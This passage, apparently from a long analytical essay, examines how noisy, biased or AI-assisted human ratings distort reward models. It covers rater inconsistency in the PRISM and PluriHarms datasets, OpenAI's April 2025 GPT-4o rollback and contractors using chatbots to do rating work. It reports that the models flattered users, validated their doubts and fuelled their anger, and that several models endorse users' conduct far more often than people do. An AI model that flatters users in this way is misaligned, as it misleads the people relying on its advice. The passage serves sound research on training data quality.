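Kirk and colleagues also report a spike of scores at exactly 50, where people had not moved the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a 50. A person who saw the same reply twice on one screen might well have scored one copy and not moved the slider for the other. That would be a fault of the interface or a lapse of attention, and we could infer little from it about whether the person had an opinion.

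A pair of identical answers that a rater scored differently would not harm a reward model trained on comparisons. The model has to give identical answers the same score, so a label that ranks one above the other has no effect on its training. The conflicting scores could do harm if a developer trained on the scores themselves, or compared each copy with some other answer.

### The same request in different words

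PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the researchers used it to test whether rewording a request changes its score. Their 673 observations come from just seven pairs of requests, with each pair rated by 90 to 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four one request was worse.

On the three equivalent pairs, raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. On the other four pairs, raters scored the milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version of the same request.

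The 16.7% figure combines very different results. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5.0% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. The share was 22.2% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24.2% for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

The pairs may not be equivalent. One of the app questions adds "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". For a pair about self-injury, the researchers had counted a similar assurance of good intentions as a real difference that should lower the score. The reactor request that mentions ignoring alarms got an average score of 79.6, while the other got 64.7. Either the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, which would be a systematic error, or the raters thought one request really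 was worse.

Without identical repeats, the effect of rewording also can't be separated from ordinary inconsistency. Some raters might have changed their score by 30 points after seeing exactly the same sentence again. A clean test would show some people the same request twice and others the request followed by a reworded version, then attribute only the extra disagreement to the wording. The researchers' own follow-up survey had 15 participants and two reworded pairs from PluriHarms, but no such control. Two participants shifted by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported average shift of 17.7 points.

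### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The most important result for a reward is that less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median level of inconsistency, the less consistent half scored the requests about 13 points lower on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. If this is right, including the inconsistent raters shifts the average towards permissiveness as well as adding noise.

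This part of the study measured inconsistency in another way, without using similar pairs. Three language models sorted the requests into themes such as child harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random requests. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues had generated theirs at graded levels of harm, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

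The measure can also make strict raters look consistent. Dividing by the rater's own baseline corrects for someone who scores everything between 90 and 100, because that person's scores vary little anywhere. It doesn't correct for a rater who puts every dangerous request at the top of the scale and every harmless one at the bottom.

Suppose two raters score 150 requests, 50 of them harmless and 100 on dangerous themes. Both give the harmless ones 0. The first gives every dangerous request 100, while the second gives 40 to the milder half of each theme and 80 to the worse half. On a dangerous theme, the first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is about 0.38, so the second counts as less consistent. The second rater's average score is also lower, at 40 compared with 67. But both might repeat every score exactly if they saw the requests again. The reported link between inconsistency and leniency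 could therefore arise even if all the raters were sure of their views.

Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to their appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters disagreed with panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half disagreed with the all-rater panels on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, although only the 17 result from filtering out inconsistent raters.

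Even 11.3% is probably more than an ordinary dataset would show. Li and colleagues chose borderline requests, with 64% generated at the middle levels of harm, so a small shift in the panel can change the majority. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, but the simulation doesn't measure how many.

If a developer used the ratio to filter raters, the remaining labels would be stricter, whatever the ratio measures. A reward model trained on those labels might make the policy refuse more often, while the developer believed the filter had only removed noise.

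Nobody has tested this step. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models with and without the inconsistent raters, and they call the effect an open question. Such a test would need more than the standard metrics. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their preferences, and that the resulting instability carried over into reward models without visibly changing those metrics.

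### Could inattention or a better noise model explain it?

None of the 14 rater traits the researchers tested, including age, education, politics, religion and experience of online abuse, clearly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so these traits may not help a developer identify inconsistent raters in advance. The theme accounted for about half of the ratio's variance, and the identity of the rater for about 11%. This fits the researchers' view that inconsistency depends on the subject, but it would also be expected if some themes contained a wider range of requests.

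Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it remains among people who passed attention checks and did well on clear cases. PluriHarms partly supports this. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing a check, and the rest gave plainly harmful requests an average rating of 92 and plainly benign ones 6.6. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, but not occasional lapses in a session that typically lasted 65 minutes.

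The three equivalent pairs can be used to estimate roughly how much lapses could explain. Nearly everyone scored both Goldman Sachs questions close to zero, so a random lapse on either would usually have left a large gap. Only 5% of raters had one. Lapses at that rate would not produce the large gaps seen in 22–24% of raters on the other two pairs. Something about those requests, whether the wording or the difficulty of judging them, made the scores less stable. This argument is weaker for PRISM, where the unmoved sliders are a sign of inattention.

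Another objection is that statisticians already have noise models that give each rater an error rate and each item its own parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the data. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that standard noise models handle errors poorly when the errors tend towards leniency. However, a model can include each rater's strictness, so this tendency is no great obstacle. Treating the kinds of rating differently is useful only if a developer can tell them apart. In the 44 PRISM cases, that took a researcher's judgement about what people could plausibly care about.

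If a rater gives an unexpectedly low score, asking them to rate the same item again can indicate whether the score was a slip or a firm but unusual opinion. A noise model cannot recover this information from single ratings.

### Repeating items on purpose

Projects that planned their repeats provide better evidence. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance. If all the pairs were equally hard and nobody declared a tie, 68% would mean that a person makes their usual choice about 80% of the time. Because these are actual preference labels repeated after a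 delay, they are more informative about training data than the PRISM scores.

Raters can be more consistent when the judgement is simpler. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, and later showed them some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. However, a one-point difference is a quarter of the scale's range, and would count as a conflict under the 15-point rule but as consistent under Ghafouri and colleagues' own guidelines for five-point scales.

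The guidelines recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one rater. But with 20 repeats and a true consistency of 68%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, too large to tell an average rater from a fairly good one. The 100 repeats per rater in their example would reduce it to less than 5 points. Developers could then give unreliable raters less weight, or space the repeats over months to look for changes in judgement.

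For important datasets, the guidelines also call for reworded versions of 10–15% of the items. The most thorough option is to retest 20–30% of items after one or two weeks and interview some of the raters. The interviews are meant to catch errors that repeated items miss, such as a rater always taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative.

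## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new group of raters enters the reward

A developer can insert repeated items into a paid rater's work, but not into users' conversations with a chatbot, where users choose the subject and whether to rate an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on such ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users.

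### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

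OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' clicks probably amplified the effect. OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of the update what the primary signal consisted of.

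### Good numbers and an uneasy team

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in extended use | Some felt it was slightly off |
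| A/B test | Clicks, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, add details from current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users.

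The two sources differ on how specific this objection was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may describe the same complaint, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as the problem.

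OpenAI launched HH because users had responded well to it and the objection was subjective. Its process also treated such concerns about behaviour less formally than safety risks, which could block a launch. OpenAI now says the decision was wrong.

### Users as raters

The update combined two of the four changes that can look alike in the labels, a change of raters and a change of instructions, because users had joined the raters and nobody had told them what to reward. These changes could produce the result without any individual's judgement drifting.

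OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT had guidelines and mostly compared answers to other people's prompts. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up judges a single answer to their own question, often about their own plans. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in this situation, though nobody has tested their conjecture on the GPT-4o data.

Users also rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out. Someone encouraged to quit a job, for example, rates the reply while still employed. A 2026 experiment suggests that this first impression can be misleading. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes the study, which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science*. Among 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up, but they trusted that AI more and wanted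 to use it again.

The people who click may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer, and 400 like it while 600 find it hollow. If 6% of the first group and 2% of the second click, the developer receives 24 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down. Two thirds of the ratings are favourable, although most people disliked the answer. (These numbers are invented, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives actual response rates.)

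Still, users know what they asked for, which a hired rater has to guess, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The risk is in treating the clicks as a complete measure of quality.

### How training amplifies a taste for agreement

Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for how much training changes any behaviour, including agreement with the user. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's view and 0 if it corrects it. For the best policy under the reward-minus-penalty goal,

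change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

As before, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty (the paper uses β for the inverse). E and Cov are the average and covariance over the starting policy's answers. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values than the rest. With light training, the change in agreement is approximately Cov(A, r)/β, so agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average.

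Another example with invented numbers shows how a reward based on users' clicks could shift a model from correcting users to agreeing with them. Suppose a user describes a bad plan, and the starting policy endorses it 20% of the time. The primary reward gives 1 point for correcting the user and 0 for agreeing. The reward from users' clicks gives 0 for correcting and 2 for agreeing. The developer trains on a weighted average of the two rewards, with β = 0.5.

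| Weight on users' clicks | Reward for correcting | Reward for agreeing | Cov(A, r) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.160 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.016 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.032 | 27% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.080 | 40% |

In the last row, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for agreeing answers and 2.72 for correcting ones, with an average of 3.65. The covariance of exp(r/β) with A is 0.2 × (7.39 − 3.65), or about 0.75. Dividing this by 3.65 gives a rise of about 20 percentage points in the share of agreeing answers, from 20% to 40%.

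The 30% row may be closer to what OpenAI means by a weakened signal. The combined reward is still higher for correcting the user, and training still reduces agreement, but only to 17%. The new model therefore endorses bad plans about five times as often as a model trained on the primary reward alone.

As in the Ramaphosa example, training has less effect when the starting policy already gives one answer almost every time. We would therefore expect less flattery about settled facts than about questions a model could plausibly answer either way, such as whether a business idea is any good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the updated GPT-4o replied that the idea "has potential".

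Average scores can also predict the effect of training poorly when training optimizes the reward strongly. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement rises from 20% to 58% because the exponential gives the rare high scores so much weight, although a developer who compared only the averages, 0.3 points for agreeing and 1 for correcting, would have predicted a fall.

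### Why the A/B test could not expose the shift

The A/B test relied on the same kind of people as the new reward, and partly on the same kind of clicks. Users who reward flattery in training will also reward it in the test, so a good result was likely whether the update had made the model more useful or only more flattering.

Suppose the old model is the example's policy that agrees 3% of the time, and the update is the one that agrees 40% of the time. Users who give agreement a 2-point advantage choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 88% of the time. If they compare the two models' answers side by side, and split evenly when both answers agree with them or both correct them, they choose the update 64% of the time. Raters who applied the standard behind the primary reward would choose it only 41% of the time, and a larger test would not close that gap.

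Counting return visits doesn't solve the problem, because people may return for the flattery. To detect the shift, OpenAI needed a standard that didn't come from users' approval, such as a fixed set of test prompts in which the user is mistaken. Its expert testers came closest to providing one, so their objection was better evidence about flattery than the A/B test, however many users the test included.

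The public reaction is harder to explain, because the users who liked HH in the test came from the same population as those who complained after the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may be no more typical than those who click thumbs-up. Flattery might also please people in a single answer but annoy them after several days. OpenAI has not given a breakdown that would distinguish between these explanations.

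### What OpenAI changed

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try models early. These users would be another self-selected group, so their approval would have to be interpreted with the same caution.

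The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. By August, OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback", according to its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It did not explain the change or say whether thumbs-up clicks still counted towards the reward. It also said it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

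### A proposal for filtering users' ratings

Since a platform can't plant test items or repeats in users' conversations, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another way to check users' ratings, based on ChatGPT's occasional requests to choose between two answers. The platform would generate one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then watch how often each user picks the stronger model's answer:

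P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

The user's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who chooses carefully. The stronger model's win rate among careful judges is μ. If μ is 74%, a user with η = 0.2 picks the stronger model about 55% of the time. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The developer can then discard the least attentive users.

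Clicks alone can't always separate a user's attentiveness from μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or mostly careless with μ at 100%. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen samples to estimate μ.

They tested the method on simulated users, typically 400 of them making 50 choices each. When a user chose carefully, a reward model determined the choice. In one test, a policy trained on all the labels beat the starting model in 63% of comparisons, and one trained only on labels from the most attentive 80% of users beat it in 67%. In another test, filtering raised the win rate by one percentage point. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference because attentive and careless users looked alike.

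The method addresses random clicking, which wasn't the main problem in April 2025. Its scale from 0 to 1 can't properly represent a user who reads carefully and always prefers flattery. Such a user looks attentive and stays in the data if the stronger model flatters more, but looks careless and is removed if the weaker one does. The filter could therefore increase or reduce flattery, depending on which two models the platform pairs. The method also requires choices between two answers, so it could not use thumbs-up clicks on single answers.

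### Flattery in later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and using the score as part of the reward in training. This resembles the correction that Shapira and colleagues derive, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing it. In the 50% row of the example, a penalty of 0.5 points would keep agreement at its starting rate of 20%. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit errors in whatever detects agreement.

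On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These tests measured sycophancy directly, while the A/B test of the April 2025 update measured how much users liked the model. The improvement may look larger than it is if the tests miss the same kinds of sycophancy as the score used in training, and OpenAI doesn't say how closely the two are related.

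Other developers' models flatter users too. In the *Science* study, 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta endorsed users' conduct far more often than people did. People endorsed it 39% of the time, and the models' average was 49 percentage points higher, by Lee's reading of the published figures. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters had blamed the writer. One company's use of thumbs-up clicks can't explain flattery across so many models. The study came out in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

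Commercial pressure can still push companies towards models that agree with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that could be about 100,000 people.

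### Which parts of the explanation outsiders can check

Although anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see the flattery, only OpenAI could examine the reward. The company released no weights or data with its statements about the added signal and the weakened primary one, which it presents as an early assessment. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries something similar, that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked, but they may simply have been repeating the same internal finding.

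OpenAI's two accounts also appear to differ on whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was new. The shorter one describes the clicks as something OpenAI routinely uses to teach its models, while the longer one describes them as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks for some other purpose in training.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as flattering because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If the reward from users' clicks was new in April, something else must have caused the flattery in March. If it was already in use, the April update may only have given existing raters more influence. OpenAI could measure the clicks' effect by retraining the April model without them and comparing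 the two versions on its sycophancy tests, but neither account reports such a comparison.

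## Contractors who used AI to rate AI, and the effect of working conditions

OpenAI chose to use its users' clicks in the reward signal. When a paid rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the source of the labels can also change without the developer knowing. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI in their work.

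### The 404 Media investigation

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. The documents are the better evidence for the scale of the work and its rules. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors review the work of others, and their written instructions ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI either, even to check grammar or translate. They should "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue," and must not tell a colleague what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

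Cox's evidence on how often contractors break the rules comes only from people who do the work. Two of three contractors on OpenAI projects said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and showed what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another source said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. That could still be a small share, since 3% of 10,000 people is 300.

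Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, but it gave no numbers. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had used AI to rate the output of AI models.

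Her remark matters because reviewers mostly look for signs of AI use in written comments, such as repetitive words and AI-style punctuation. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, selects that answer and writes the comment by hand, reviewers have little to notice except how fast the rater worked.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and admitted to spoiling labels on purpose. The contractor would either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst answer, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. The article includes no documents to confirm the account.

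The contractor's doubt is justified up to a point. In the Ramaphosa example, the correct answer normally wins 73.1% of comparisons. If saboteurs who always recognise and reject the correct answer supply 1% of the labels, its learned advantage falls from 1 to 0.96. They would have to supply about 32% to reverse the order. Raters who choose at random can weaken the preference but never reverse it. The risk is greater where few people do the work. In Anthropic's 2022 project, about 20 people produced most of the data, so any one of them could have supplied most of the labels on a narrow subject.

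The effect on any reward model is unknown. Cox does not report how many labels contractors produced with AI, whether vendors discarded those labels after a dismissal, or what OpenAI trained on any that were kept.

### How often crowd workers use AI

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize a medical abstract, a task chosen because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. Because ready-made detectors did badly, they trained their own classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from older ones written by people. It attributed 33–46% of the new summaries to AI, depending on the threshold for labelling a summary as AI-written. The sample had only 46 summaries, so the confidence intervals range from 20% to 61%. GPTZero, the detector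 that OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use, identified only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written.

The next month, the team gave the same task to workers on Prolific, a platform for research studies, and again found AI use in about a third of the summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports this experiment and a second one, in which asking workers not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was unreliable. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used it, only 11 admitted it.

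Newer figures vary so much that the platform and the task seem to matter more than the year. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Relying largely on copy-and-paste records, they suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, but they had no independent way to confirm this.

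The largest study examined what people had asked ChatGPT instead of relying on detectors. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the dates and times of their work on Prolific. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, although 68% of them had used it at least once. The share did not detectably increase over the period.

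Over half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the form that preference labels take. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. Prolific's optional AI detector would have missed the choices and ratings because it checks only open-ended answers. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 whose instructions visibly banned AI.

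The 1% figure may be too low for professional rating. It covers only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Assistance was also more likely on longer and better-paid tasks, and specialist rating is often long and well paid. The figure could also be too high, because the study left out people who seldom use ChatGPT, and vendors may watch their contractors more closely than academics watch survey participants.

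21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend checking each person's work across many studies, much like the instruction to judge overall patterns. In a preference dataset with one rater per comparison, the effect of a few heavy AI users could also be concentrated in the subjects they rated.

### When raters ask the same model

Raters who consult the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes, even if they make no more mistakes than before. In the Ramaphosa example, suppose that a chatbot picks the better answer in 73.1% of similar pairs, as often as a rater does, that it gives everyone the same verdict, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the raters' own.

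| Share of raters who copy the chatbot | One label correct | Two raters agree | Majority of three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 60.7% | 82.2% |
| 25% | 73.1% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 73.1% | 100% | 73.1% |

As more raters copy, agreement rises but asking several people becomes less useful. If all of them copy, three labels on a pair give no more information than one.

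A vendor that dismissed the raters who disagreed most with their colleagues would make the problem worse, because it would remove the independent raters first. If half of the raters copy an AI's ratings, a copier matches a random colleague 80% of the time, while an independent rater does so only 61% of the time.

Real raters use different chatbots and word their questions differently, so their mistakes would overlap less than in the table. The nearest evidence comes from the 2023 summaries on Prolific, where Veselovsky and colleagues scored the similarity of the texts at 45.6% for those their classifier attributed to AI and 27.1% for the rest. Raters' choices between two answers might overlap more or less than the summaries did.

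The summaries attributed to AI also kept more of the abstracts' essential terms, 40.1% compared with 31.2%. AI help could likewise make labels more accurate and less independent, especially now that models check facts better than many raters do. But a rater who copies a model adds nothing that the developer could not get from the model directly. If the developer permits AI help, it at least knows what the rater saw, whereas it can mistake undisclosed help for a person's independent confirmation of the model.

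The problem is worse if the chatbot is closely related to the policy being trained, because the policy then partly grades itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that when a model judges comparisons, its own answering style can carry over into the labels and then into the model trained on them.

### Time limits, unclear standards and distressing material

Raters who don't use AI can still make the same errors as each other if they work under the same conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the conditions of US data workers. The two groups surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025.

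Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt the time was often too short for accurate work. One worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. Another had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Such raters can judge only the material they have had time to see, like the readers in the mouse-tracking study who stopped partway through an answer.

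More than 60% of the contractors skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limits. Skipping a task is better than guessing, but it changes which answers receive labels. If raters mostly skip long answers, the reward model will learn little about what makes a long answer good.

Only 14% of respondents found the criteria for remaining in good standing completely clear, and 46% were given tasks without adequate training at least several times a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that raters of Google's Gemini model used to pass specialised answers to somebody with more knowledge, but in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

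Pressure to work fast also makes AI use harder to detect. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects treat very quick work as suspicious, but a rater may be quick because the vendor demands it, and an impossible time limit gives raters a reason to use a chatbot.

Some of the material is distressing. Respondents described watching videos of people dying and of animals being tortured. Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. Employers offered no mental health support to 62% of respondents.

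The survey can't show how common these conditions are among preference raters. The organisers recruited through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and the union has an interest in the findings. Many respondents moderate content, write or rate search results rather than compare a model's answers. The survey recorded what workers thought of their conditions but didn't measure how accurate their labels were.

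### The rater state hypothesis

In a paper first posted in July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain can change what raters reward. They define rater state as a rater's current emotions, attention and self-regulation under the conditions of the work. A rater state shift is a systematic and lasting change in that state. The shift becomes a rater state confound when the label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. Confounds that are correlated among raters produce correlated rater state bias.

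A rater who has read about abuse for weeks might come to prefer an answer that only offers comfort over one that also suggests where to find help. The strain might come from safety work the rater does for the same vendor, or from comparing answers to users who write about self-harm or violence.

Ordinary moods push different raters in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel out over many labels. Lasting strain would skew the labels if it pushed most of the affected raters the same way, even if they never spoke to each other. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, strain affecting a fifth of the labels turns an even split between two answers into 53 to 47 in favour of the soothing one. The change is small for one pair, but it would recur wherever users are in distress.

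The hypothesis leads to five predictions. One concerns the raters themselves, who should increasingly favour unconditional validation the longer they have worked with distressing material. Only a company that holds individual rating histories can test it. The other four concern finished models:

- The soothing style should be strongest in replies about trauma or loneliness, and close to normal in replies to factual questions.
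- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional subjects.
- With distressed users, affected models should spend more sentences validating feelings and fewer on coping strategies or other help.
- When a message hints at suicidal thoughts, affected models should more often engage supportively and less often give a stock refusal.

Outsiders can examine the models' replies, but finding this pattern would reveal little about raters, because a company may deliberately train its model to be gentler with people in distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this rival explanation, but they mainly contrast their predictions with a model that has become equally warm on every subject, an alternative that is easy to rule out.

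They have no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The direction of any effect is also unknown, since long exposure might numb raters and make them impatient with comforting answers. Their planned pilot study will test their measures of style on successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model that learned partly from GPT-4o's preference ratings, so it cannot show what strained people prefer. They also suggest comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, subject to ethical review. Such an experiment could show the direction of any effect before anyone looked for it in a finished model.

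### Unaided skill after working with AI

Raters who rely on a chatbot might also become worse at judging without it. The evidence is indirect and comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced a system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The same 19 experienced endoscopists performed 795 in the three months before and 648 in the three months after, when the system was on for some days and off for others. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

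The study had no comparison group, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of colonoscopies almost doubled. The patients also differed somewhat, although the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The two centres with the highest detection rates fell the most, which could partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss of skill only in this study.

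A Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after a period of using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once endoscopists stop using AI.

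A contractor who consults a chatbot on some tasks and not on others is closer to the Polish situation, but choosing between two written answers is a very different skill from spotting a polyp on a screen. To look for the same effect among raters, a developer would need a record of their accuracy from before they started using AI, and would not know when that was if the raters hid their AI use.

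## How examination bodies detect scorers whose standards shift

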